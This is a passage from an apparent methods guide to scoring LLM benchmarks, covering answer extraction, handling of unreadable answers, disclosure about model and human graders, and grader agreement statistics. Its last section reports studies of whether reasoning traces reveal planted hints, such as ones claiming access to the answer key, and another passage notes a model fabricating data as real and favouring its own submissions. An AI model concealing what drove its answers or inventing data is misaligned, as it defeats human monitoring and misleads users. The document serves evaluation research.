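The loose pattern list extracts a number that follows "answer is" or "final answer", or an equals sign at the end. If none of these patterns matches, it takes the last number. It accepts the widest range of phrasings but has by far the lowest score. Using only the last number would have found 1,192 correct answers, so the earlier patterns must have lost at least 472 of them by matching an intermediate step. Adding a pattern can therefore lower a score.

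The experiment does not show which score is right. Verma did not try an equivalence checker on these answers and does not recommend the last-number rule in general. His separate test of generation caps gave 92.04% for the same model, questions and cap, higher than all three scores. The two runs must have differed in some other way, probably in the prompt or the extraction rule.

### The usual disagreement and the extreme one

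A gap of 36 points is unusual. Comparing several models under the same rules helps show what is typical. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, RedSage-Bench calculates three scores from the same responses and does not specify which is official. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the answer, prefix match requires the response to begin with it, and a pattern search looks for the letter in the text.

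| Model | Exact match (%) | Prefix match (%) | Pattern search (%) | Gap between exact and prefix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 0.0 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 0.8 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.2 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 24.5 |
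| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.5 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 |

The median gap between exact-match and prefix-match scores is 1.3 points, and the largest is 79.7. Neither figure alone describes the models well, because the choice of rule hardly affects six of them and changes the scores of the other four by at least 24.5 points. A tester who tried both rules only on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 would conclude that the rules were interchangeable. The choice also affects the ranking. RedSage-Qwen3 is 68 points behind Foundation-Sec under exact match and 7 points ahead under prefix match.

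Two rules can agree on a score even when neither works. GPT-OSS scored 0.1% under both exact and prefix match because both rules failed on nearly all of its responses. With the researchers' own prompt, settings and model grader, it scored between 80.5% and 90.2% on the benchmark's five tasks.

Extraction errors are most harmful when they affect one side of a comparison more than the other. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test of whether a misleading hint makes a model answer incorrectly. At first, 154 of 400 responses scored as correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. The prompt had asked for a source citation, and the extraction rule kept the citation as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the citations, all 800 responses were correct. The hint had changed how often the model added a citation but had no effect on its accuracy.

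### Reading probabilities instead of text

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of having it generate text, as the original MMLU code does. This removes the need for an extraction rule, but the program has to read the probabilities at the position where the answer belongs.

Verma's MMLU test of Qwen3-14B, which the previous section used as an example of interference from chat markers, covers both approaches.

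| Source of the answer | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in the generated text | Chat format, no examples | 77.2% |
| Probabilities of the options | Plain text, five examples | 75.8% |
| Letter in the generated text | Chat format, five examples | 75.2% |
| Probabilities of the letters at the first position | Chat format | 21.1% |

Scoring by probabilities failed only when combined with the chat format. Probabilities gave a normal score with the plain prompt, and the chat format gave a normal score with generated text. The three working methods still differ by 2 points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

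Neither approach consistently gives higher scores. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% from probabilities and 45.7% from text, whereas Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from text. The median gap in their comparison was 2.8 points. Biderman and colleagues report a similar case with an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on the easy part of a school science test. It scored 72.4% when the prompt omitted the options and the program compared the probabilities of the full answers, but only 26.5%, about chance, with lettered options. Researchers who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

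Many commercial APIs do not return these probabilities, so Berriche and colleagues could not include GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the comparison. A results table that combines open-weight models scored from probabilities with commercial models scored from text compares two scoring methods as well as two groups of models.

### The denominator rule

However good the extraction rule, some responses will yield no answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the rule finds an answer in 80 responses, and 60 of those answers are correct. The score is 60% with the unreadable responses counted as wrong and 75% without them. With c for correct answers, v for readable ones and n for all questions, the two scores are related by:

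c / n = (c / v) × (v / n)

In the example, the 60% score is the 75% score multiplied by the readable share, v / n, which is 80%. A reader who knows this share can convert either score into the other. Without it, the reader cannot tell whether this model is better than a rival that gave 100 readable answers and got 70 right. The rival leads 70% to 60% if unreadable answers count as wrong, but trails 70% to 75% if they are excluded.

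Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in a task that asks models to match a vulnerability to a type of software weakness. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's code excludes unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%, the highest of the ten models. Its score would be 0.2% if every question counted. With the researchers' standard settings, the model produced readable answers and scored 70.9%, so neither earlier score is a good measure of its ability.

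In a less obvious case, Llama-3.3's score on a multiple-choice task from the same benchmark falls from 66.1% to 24.7% when unreadable answers count as wrong.

If the score is an average error instead of a share of correct answers, the tester must also decide what error to assign to a missing answer. AthenaBench, another benchmark in the audit, rates predicted severity codes by their distance from the correct value and leaves out unreadable ones. When Berriche and colleagues gave the unreadable codes the largest possible error, the scores of the nine affected models fell by a median of 55.9 points.

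*ABCD* instead assigns a random option to a response without an answer. With ten options per question, this would add two correct answers on average in the example above, for a score of 62%.

Leaving out unreadable answers is harmless only if the model would have done equally well on those questions. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's yes-or-no judgments, found reason to doubt that it would. Of the 84,088 responses, 7.1% contained no identifiable yes or no, and this share depended on the experimental condition. The share was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which both tended to give conditional answers starting with phrases such as "This depends on". The author repeated the main analysis without Opus, which left the result unchanged to two decimal places, and also recalculated it under the most extreme assumptions about the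 missing answers. Under such assumptions, the score on the 100-question test would be 60% if all 20 missing answers were wrong and 80% if all were right.

The treatment of a missing answer should also depend on its cause. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which analyses results on the test Humanity's Last Exam, reports that 8.2% of responses were unreadable, mostly because of empty outputs, failed API requests or crashes. A failed request doesn't measure a model's knowledge, so the tester should repeat it and report any that still fail. Similarly, the harness from Berriche and colleagues leaves out a question if the grader fails but counts an empty answer from the tested model as wrong.

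### Whether bad formatting should count as an error

Researchers disagree about whether to mark a response wrong when it contains the right answer in the wrong format. One argument for doing so is that following instructions is part of the task. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) makes this argument for multilingual tests. Its extraction rule failed on 97.99% of the Korean responses from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, but on only 13.33% of the English ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the model follows instructions less well in Korean. Another argument is practical, that a wrong format will break software that passes the model's output to another program.

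*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so that a model cannot improve its score by declining to answer hard questions. This rule also keeps the denominator the same for every model.

The opposing argument is that a test of knowledge or reasoning should measure only that. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, counts unreadable answers as errors but acknowledges that this mixes accuracy with instruction-following. Of 38,377 documents, 9 produced unreadable answers from gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 from Mistral 7B. The audit therefore also reports accuracy without the unreadable answers, which is about three points higher for Mistral. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was designed to test formatting.

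Strong models also lose marks over formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) set linguistics problems with several answers each, and its scoring program compared the answers line by line, so a model that missed one line could lose the marks for all the correct answers after it. Simple repairs, such as removing item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, and they never lowered a score. None of the top six teams kept step-by-step reasoning in their final runs, partly because it made the answers harder to extract.

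The Korean example supports this side better than the one it was meant to support. When the researchers later applied an improved Korean extraction rule to the same responses, the failure rate fell below 15% for every model, so most of Gemma's Korean responses must have contained an answer that the first rule missed. The researchers then read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two.

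For a test of knowledge or reasoning, a sensible procedure is to improve the extraction rule until a hand check of rejected answers finds almost none that are recoverable, count those still rejected as wrong, and report separately how often each model followed the format. This preserves the incentive intended in *JMed48k*, because a model still gains nothing by not answering. A strict rule makes sense when the format itself is being tested.

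Refusals are hard to classify under this scheme. When *JMed48k* removed the figures from some questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 models occasionally returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. This is a reasonable reply, but it scores the same as a wrong guess. A separate count of refusals lets readers tell the two apart.

### What to disclose

Verma's list of what to report covers the extraction rule, normalization, multiple candidates, missing answers and the grader. The cases above justify adding refusals and the share of unreadable answers, and being specific about each item:

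- The exact extraction rule and its version, preferably as code. If a language model does the extraction, the report should also give its name, prompt and decoding settings. If the rule changed during the run, the tester should apply the final version to every response, as in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, where rescoring all 804 outputs changed no marks.
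- Normalization, including the treatment of commas, signs, decimals, percentages and units. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, the scoring program rejected "115 students" because the list of accepted answers contained only the number.
- The choice between several candidate answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the last valid answer that the model put in a box. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) passes conflicting answers to a panel of three model graders.
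- The denominator rule for missing answers, with the score under both rules if they differ noticeably.
- The number of refusals and how they affect the score.
- The share of unreadable answers for each model and condition, broken down into empty outputs, failed requests, truncated answers and text in which the rule found nothing.

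## What to disclose about a grader

Naming the model that graded the answers is a start, but the same model can give different marks with a different prompt, scale or answer key. Eight items identify a model grader:

- the exact model and version, and the date of the run
- the full prompt, including how many answers the grader receives at once and in what order
- the rubric, meaning the written criteria for each mark
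- any reference answer or other material that the grader receives
- the rating scale, and the threshold for a pass if there is one
- the decoding settings, including the reasoning effort
- how many times the grader marks each answer, and the rule that combines the marks
- what happens when the program cannot read a verdict

Published results differ on how much these choices matter. In some experiments, changing the grader moved the score by tens of points, while in others graders were nearly interchangeable. Much of the difference depends on whether the grader had a reference answer, and whether the researchers looked at rankings, average scores or individual marks.

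### Equal accuracy, different errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models as graders on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each question came with the verified answer and an answer written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the grader had to mark "correct" or "incorrect". They tested each model at two levels of reasoning effort and with three prompts, the shortest a bare instruction and the longest adding detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and examples. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across the 60 combinations.

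The graders made different kinds of errors, however. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are wrong answers marked correct. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The longest prompt lowered average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% and made nine of the ten models stricter.

These figures are much larger than the resulting changes in a benchmark score, because leniency is a share of the errors and the errors are few. False passes raise the score and false fails lower it. With a for the grader's accuracy and L for its leniency, the grader changes the score by:

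(1 − a) × (2L − 1)

| Grader | Accuracy | Leniency | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 94.1% | 97.2% | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 95.6% | 41.1% | −0.8 |
| All ten models, shortest prompt | 96.6% | 81.3% | +2.1 |
| All ten models, longest prompt | 96.0% | 52.4% | +0.2 |

Swapping one of these two models for the other would therefore change the score for the same answers by 6.4 points, and using the longest prompt would lower it by 1.9 points on average. A lenient grader also tends to narrow the score gaps between evaluated models, because weak models produce more wrong answers that it can mark correct.

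A longer prompt can make a grader less accurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.1% with the shortest prompt to 93.7% with the longest, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 97.4% to 93.5%. Readers need the text of the prompt because they can't tell from a description such as "detailed grading instructions" whether the prompt raised or lowered the marks.

The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth where at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed, so an error that nearly all graders shared would not be counted as one. They judged the other 47 items by hand. On those items, two graders that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. The researchers also suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because another Gemini model wrote the answers.

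The exact version matters because if a tester replaces the grader between two evaluations, readers may mistake the change in scores for a change in the tested models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined two upgrade paths for graders: four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. On three of the paper's four datasets, the grader picked the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with existing labels.

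Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Readers therefore can't assume that a newer or larger grader is better for a given task.

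### What the grader receives

A grader's access to a reference answer can matter more than the choice of model. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about research on perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They calculated every reference answer from a database of 45,441 device records, so they could determine the correct mark for each answer without human judgment. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

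Three graders marked all the answers under three conditions. In the first, they received the reference answer and a rule for how far an answer could deviate from it. In the second, they received the material the system had retrieved, which was up to eight passages of text and, for one system, its database queries and their results. In the third, they received only the question and the answer. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement with the true marks exceeds chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

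| Grader | Extra material | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
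| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Qwen3-8B, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, had a higher kappa when it was given the reference answer than Claude Opus 5.5 had without it. The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, because eight passages can't confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers.

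Neither the average score nor the raw agreement rate would have exposed the problem. With the retrieved material, Opus's verdicts gave an average score of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, but only because its false passes and false fails cancelled out. With no extra material, its verdicts were right 84.9% of the time, but a grader that marked every answer wrong would have been right 79.6% of the time.

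Error rates also varied across the six systems. Without the reference answer, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, and between 6% and 11% of those from the systems that searched text. It therefore scored the database system at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Both Qwen3 graders gave first place to the worst system, which answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

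A rubric often includes both a reference answer and criteria for partial marks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which of the two matters. Six inexpensive grader configurations marked answers to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, first with the full rubric and then with parts of it removed. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers), was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the reference answer alone. With neither the reference answer nor the criteria, it fell to 0.628 and the average mark rose by 7.4 percentage points.

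The marks still separated the answers as well as before on a mathematics question that a grader could solve itself, but their spread shrank to about a third of its earlier size on questions that depended on the official answer. A report should therefore specify what the grader received for each type of question, and publish the rubric and reference answers unless the test must stay secret.

### Scale, order and batches

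The choice of rating scale can shift the average rating even after conversion to a common range. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models rate more than 500 sentences for toxicity and a similar number for sentiment. They used three prompts and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), then converted all the ratings to the 1 to 7 scale.

Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, although the typical change was 0.19. Most of the variation came from the scale centred on zero, on which graders rated sentences 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Without that scale, the typical change was 0.07 points. The scale also affected which graders came closest to the human ratings. For sentiment,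 Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100.

When a grader compares two responses, their order can change the verdict. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the two responses changed 32.0% of the verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7. The report should state whether the tester kept one order, randomised it or ran both. If the tester ran both, the report should also state how often the verdict changed.

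Some testers save money by sending the grader many answers in one request. Han and colleagues gave Opus batches of 10 or 25 answers, with random labels to hide which system produced each one. But they filled the batches in system order, so most batches contained answers from only one system, and Opus could in principle have picked up on a shared style. In a check on 1,508 answers, grading several batches per session instead of one changed 4% of Opus's verdicts, but its agreement with the true marks changed by only 1.1 points.

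### Models that grade their own work

Testers often worry that a model will favour its own output. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) asked seven models to find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. Each model then graded all seven models' submissions against a 26-item rubric. Models scored their own final submissions about 9 percentage points higher than the other six graders did on average.

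| Model | Its mark for its own final submissions, compared with the other graders' average (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

The 9-point average reflects both favouritism and general leniency. As Alexander points out, the models that gave their own work high marks tended to give high marks overall. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average of 78% across all the submissions they graded, while Opus 5.5 gave 55%.

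Some of the gap may also come from errors that a weak grader cannot detect. Haiku 4.5 scored its own first submissions at 54% on average, while Opus 5.5 scored them at 2% and GPT-6 Sol at 0%. In 15 of the 21 submissions, Haiku had generated data and presented them as real, which should have earned a zero under the rubric.

A tester can measure favouritism by subtracting a grader's generosity towards other models' answers from its generosity towards its own. Lin's figures allow this for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Luna graders gave Luna's answers 1.3 points more than Sonnet graders did (87.4% against 86.1%), and gave Sonnet's answers 2.2 points more (88.6% against 86.4%). Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves −0.9 points, so there is no sign that either model favoured its own answers. Lin's graders had official answers for most questions, whereas Alexander's judged open-ended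 projects, which may leave more room for favouritism. A report should disclose when the grader and a tested model are the same or come from the same developer, and give the grader's average mark for every model.

### Settings, repeats and unreadable verdicts

Reasoning effort had little effect on graders that had a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found accuracy of 96.4% with low effort and 96.5% with medium effort, and the 2.3-point difference in leniency was not statistically significant. Lin found that effort changed the average mark by at most 0.6 points, but that higher effort made marks more repeatable. The standard deviation of Luna's repeated marks fell from 8.0 points at low effort to 3.8 at high effort. Without the official answers, graders with low effort moved further from the original marks than those with high effort.

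Repeating the grading shows how much of a difference between two scores could be noise. Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on 99.7% of 300 solar-cell answers when it had the reference answer, and on 97.3% when it had only the question and the answer being graded. Marks on a long rubric vary more. In Alexander's study, three marks from the same grader for the same final submission differed by almost 4 points on average and were identical for only 12% of submissions. About half of the score changes in the final round of revision were smaller than the grader's variation, so a tester who graded each version once could easily have mistaken noise for progress.

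Combining repeated marks removes some of this noise but not a grader's consistent errors. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Errors in repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models, so extra votes mostly repeated the first. Readers therefore learn little from "majority of five" without a measure of how often the five votes differed.

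Extracting a verdict from a grader's response also requires a rule, and a bad fallback for unreadable verdicts can distort the result undetected. Yang and colleagues had pairs of graders debate which of two responses was better. If the program could not read a grader's first verdict, it recorded "A", and if it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. Some of this gain could have come from replacing default "A"s with real verdicts, but the researchers had not saved the raw responses or counted the failures, so they do not attribute the gain to the debate.

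Alexander's procedure avoids this problem. The program repeated the request if a grade was unreadable or left out a rubric item, and recorded how often this happened. Three of the seven graders never returned an unusable grade. Haiku 4.5 returned one in 49 of roughly 600 gradings, but repeating the request eventually produced a usable grade in all 49. Another 51 gradings across all the models ended without a grade because the submission was too long for the grader. A report should count these separately, since a longer submission is not necessarily worse.

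### When graders are nearly interchangeable

Lin's main experiment is the best evidence that the choice of grader need not matter. Luna and Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 exam questions and then graded all the answers three times. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. More expensive graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave much the same marks. As a check, the graders also marked blank answer sheets, which received zero every time, and the official answers, which averaged 99.0% of full marks.

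*TutorCaseBench* (2026) reports similar stability in the ranking of eleven models. The benchmark tests how models respond to students who refuse tasks, withdraw or become upset, and a response passes if it meets at least one criterion drawn from published case studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same 4,323 responses with the same prompt and rubrics. The rankings from any two graders correlated at 0.96 or 0.97.

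Four conditions separate these results from the less reassuring ones.

Lin's graders had official answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and the graders in *TutorCaseBench* had specific criteria for each case. The solar-cell graders did worst when they had neither reference answers nor criteria. Graders can still differ when they have a reference answer. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, where they had one, the choice of grader model could change the score by 6.4 points.

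A grader's capability also matters. Lin's inexpensive models are far more capable than Qwen3-8B, which, as a grader, gave a score of 32.5% instead of 20.4% on the solar-cell questions even when it had the reference answer. Lin acknowledges that the experiment does not show how weak a grader can be before its marks deteriorate.

Rankings are also more stable than individual marks or average scores. In *TutorCaseBench*, the kappa between two graders' verdicts on individual responses was only 0.75 or 0.76. If both graders pass about 46% of responses, the average rate in the benchmark, they disagree on roughly one response in eight. In Alexander's results, apart from Haiku 4.5, the graders' marks correlated at 0.78 to 0.99, yet the average mark for the same submissions ranged from 55% to 78% depending on the grader. Lin's figure of 0.2% can mislead, because the twelve graders' average marks still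 ranged from 84.5% to 88.9%. That difference would not matter much if one grader marked every model, but it could reverse a comparison between two reports that used different graders.

Disagreement between graders is more likely to change a ranking when the models' scores are close. Scores in *TutorCaseBench* ranged from 31.7% to 55.8%, so modest disagreement rarely changed the order. In the solar-cell study, Opus with the retrieved material swapped only two neighbouring systems, whose true scores differed by 0.7 points.

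Agreement between graders also does not prove that their marks are correct. No human marked the answers in Lin's experiment, and the essays received nearly identical marks with or without a rubric. The six models may have written equally good essays, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose from bad.

### Human graders

Human graders also vary in skill, instructions and consistency, and papers often disclose little about them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, drew up 20 reportable criteria and applied them to 284 papers from language-processing conferences in which people evaluated long generated texts. The median paper met seven. They counted a criterion as met if a paper gave any information on it, so they probably overestimate how much of the reporting is adequate.

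| Information about human graders | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Any background information, such as education or language | 71% |
| Instructions or guidelines | 52% |
| Agreement between graders | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 31% |
| Training or other quality procedures | 22% |
| Criteria for including or excluding graders | 14% |

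Graders' qualifications matter most when the task requires expertise. Of the papers that gave some background information, 50% used people described as domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. An author who can tell which output came from the new system may favour it, even unintentionally. A report should therefore say whether the graders were blinded to which system produced each answer, even though the 20 criteria do not include this.

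Readers also need to know how many graders marked each item, which Mei and colleagues collected only as additional information. The total number of graders is not enough, because three graders may each have marked a different third of the answers, in which case nobody can calculate how well they agreed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen rated each one for toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The lower value means that the human standard for toxicity is less certain, so a model grader's distance from it is harder to interpret.

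Mei and colleagues consider an agreement rate less necessary when graders settle their disagreements by discussion. Reporting the agreement rate from before the discussion is still useful, because it shows how many final marks depended on one grader persuading another.

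## Using several graders and reporting their disagreement

When two graders mark the same stored answers and disagree, the tester can publish their scores separately, give a range or combine the marks in a vote. The right choice depends on whether the graders judge the same thing and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three graders, one set of reasoning traces

Safety researchers hope to monitor reasoning models by reading the reasoning trace that precedes each answer. This works only if the trace shows what influenced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested this with planted hints. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. A grader then judged whether the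 trace contains an acknowledgment that the hint influenced the answer. Young calls the share of traces with such an acknowledgment the faithfulness rate.

Young applied three graders to all 10,276 traces:

- The pattern grader looks for phrases such as "Stanford professor" or "previous conversation", and scored the models at 74.4% overall.
- The two-stage grader accepts every trace that matches a pattern and sends the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote. Its score was 82.6%.
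- Claude Sonnet 4 read every trace. Its prompt asks whether the model relied on the hint, so a trace fails if it mentions the hint and then works out the answer independently. Its score was 69.7%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, gives the patterns and prompts. In the two-stage grader, a trace that matches a pattern passes on that basis alone, so the grader can never score below the patterns alone. Only the remaining traces go to its three language models, which received the same strict prompt as Sonnet. The pattern grader's figure is less certain than the other two, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% instead of 74.4%. The comparisons below therefore use the two-stage grader and Sonnet.

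The choice between them changes the order of the models.

| Model | Two-stage grader (%) | Rank | Sonnet (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 1 | 68.3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 2 | 89.9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 4 | 74.8 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 5 | 84.9 | 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9 | 9 | 81.0 | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 12 | 39.7 | 12 |

The rank correlation across all twelve models is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so the stability of the ranking is very uncertain. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is true of last place but not of Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. Qwen's drop to seventh under Sonnet is partly due to the aggregation rule. Sonnet accepted 24.2% of Qwen's traces after a hint from a professor, against 96.4% after a hint about the grading key. If each type of hint counts equally, Qwen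 comes third under Sonnet.

The choice of grader also explains part of the gap between two studies' results for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young reported 94.8% with one grader and 74.8% with the other. The 20 points between Young's figures come from the grader alone, because the traces are identical. The remaining 36 points could have several causes, and Young lists more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader criterion for acknowledgment. The published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

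The disagreement depends heavily on the type of hint.

| What the hint claims | Cases | Two-stage grader (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is X | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose X in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A metadata tag gives X as the answer key | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automated grading system expects X | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
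| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed X | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The two-stage grader accepts the trace because its patterns match "professor suggested". Sonnet rejects it because the model gives the analysis as the reason for its answer. The verdicts can reverse with the metadata hint. If the model picks D because it fits "the expected format", the two-stage grader finds no keyword and rejects the trace, but Sonnet may accept it, reading the phrase as a reference to the tag.

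Young does not claim that either grader is right, and the study has no human labels that could decide it. It ends with four recommendations for research on faithfulness:

- describe the grader exactly, including the full prompt of any language model
- report a range across graders instead of a single figure
- apply at least two graders to the same data and check how well they agree
- be cautious about comparing figures from papers that used different graders

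The advice to describe the grader and compare results cautiously applies to any benchmark. Grader agreement and score ranges need more care because they are easy to misread.

### Calculating agreement: kappa and McNemar's test

For the 2,034 traces with a hint from a professor, the verdicts were as follows.

| | Sonnet: yes | Sonnet: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage grader: yes | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
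| Two-stage grader: no | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The two graders gave the same verdict on 1,149 traces (1,095 + 54), or 56.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance.

1. The two-stage grader said yes to 97.2% of the traces and Sonnet to 53.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.972 × 0.539 = 52.4% of the traces.
2. Both would say no to 0.028 × 0.461 = 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 53.7%.
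3. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Kappa is only 0.06 because the two-stage grader accepted far more traces than Sonnet did, not because the graders answered almost at random. The table shows that the two-stage grader accepted all but two of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted. Given how many traces each grader accepted, they could have agreed on at most 1,097 + 56 = 1,153, which would give a kappa of 0.064, barely above the actual value. A report should therefore print the whole table, since readers cannot tell from kappa alone whether graders differ in strictness or disagree at random.

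McNemar's test makes that distinction by looking only at the traces on which the graders disagree. Let b be the number that only the two-stage grader accepted and c the number that only Sonnet accepted. If the graders were equally strict, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (883 − 2)² / 885 ≈ 877

For equally strict graders, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance cannot explain the difference.

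The same two numbers also give the gap between the scores, (b − c) / n, and the share of items on which the graders disagree, (b + c) / n. The gap can be much smaller than the share because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Across all five types of hint, the two-stage grader alone accepted 2,046 traces and Sonnet alone accepted 722. The graders disagreed on 26.9% of the traces, but their scores differed by only 12.9 percentage points. If b and c had been equal, the scores would have matched and McNemar's test would have shown no difference, even with the same number of disagreements.

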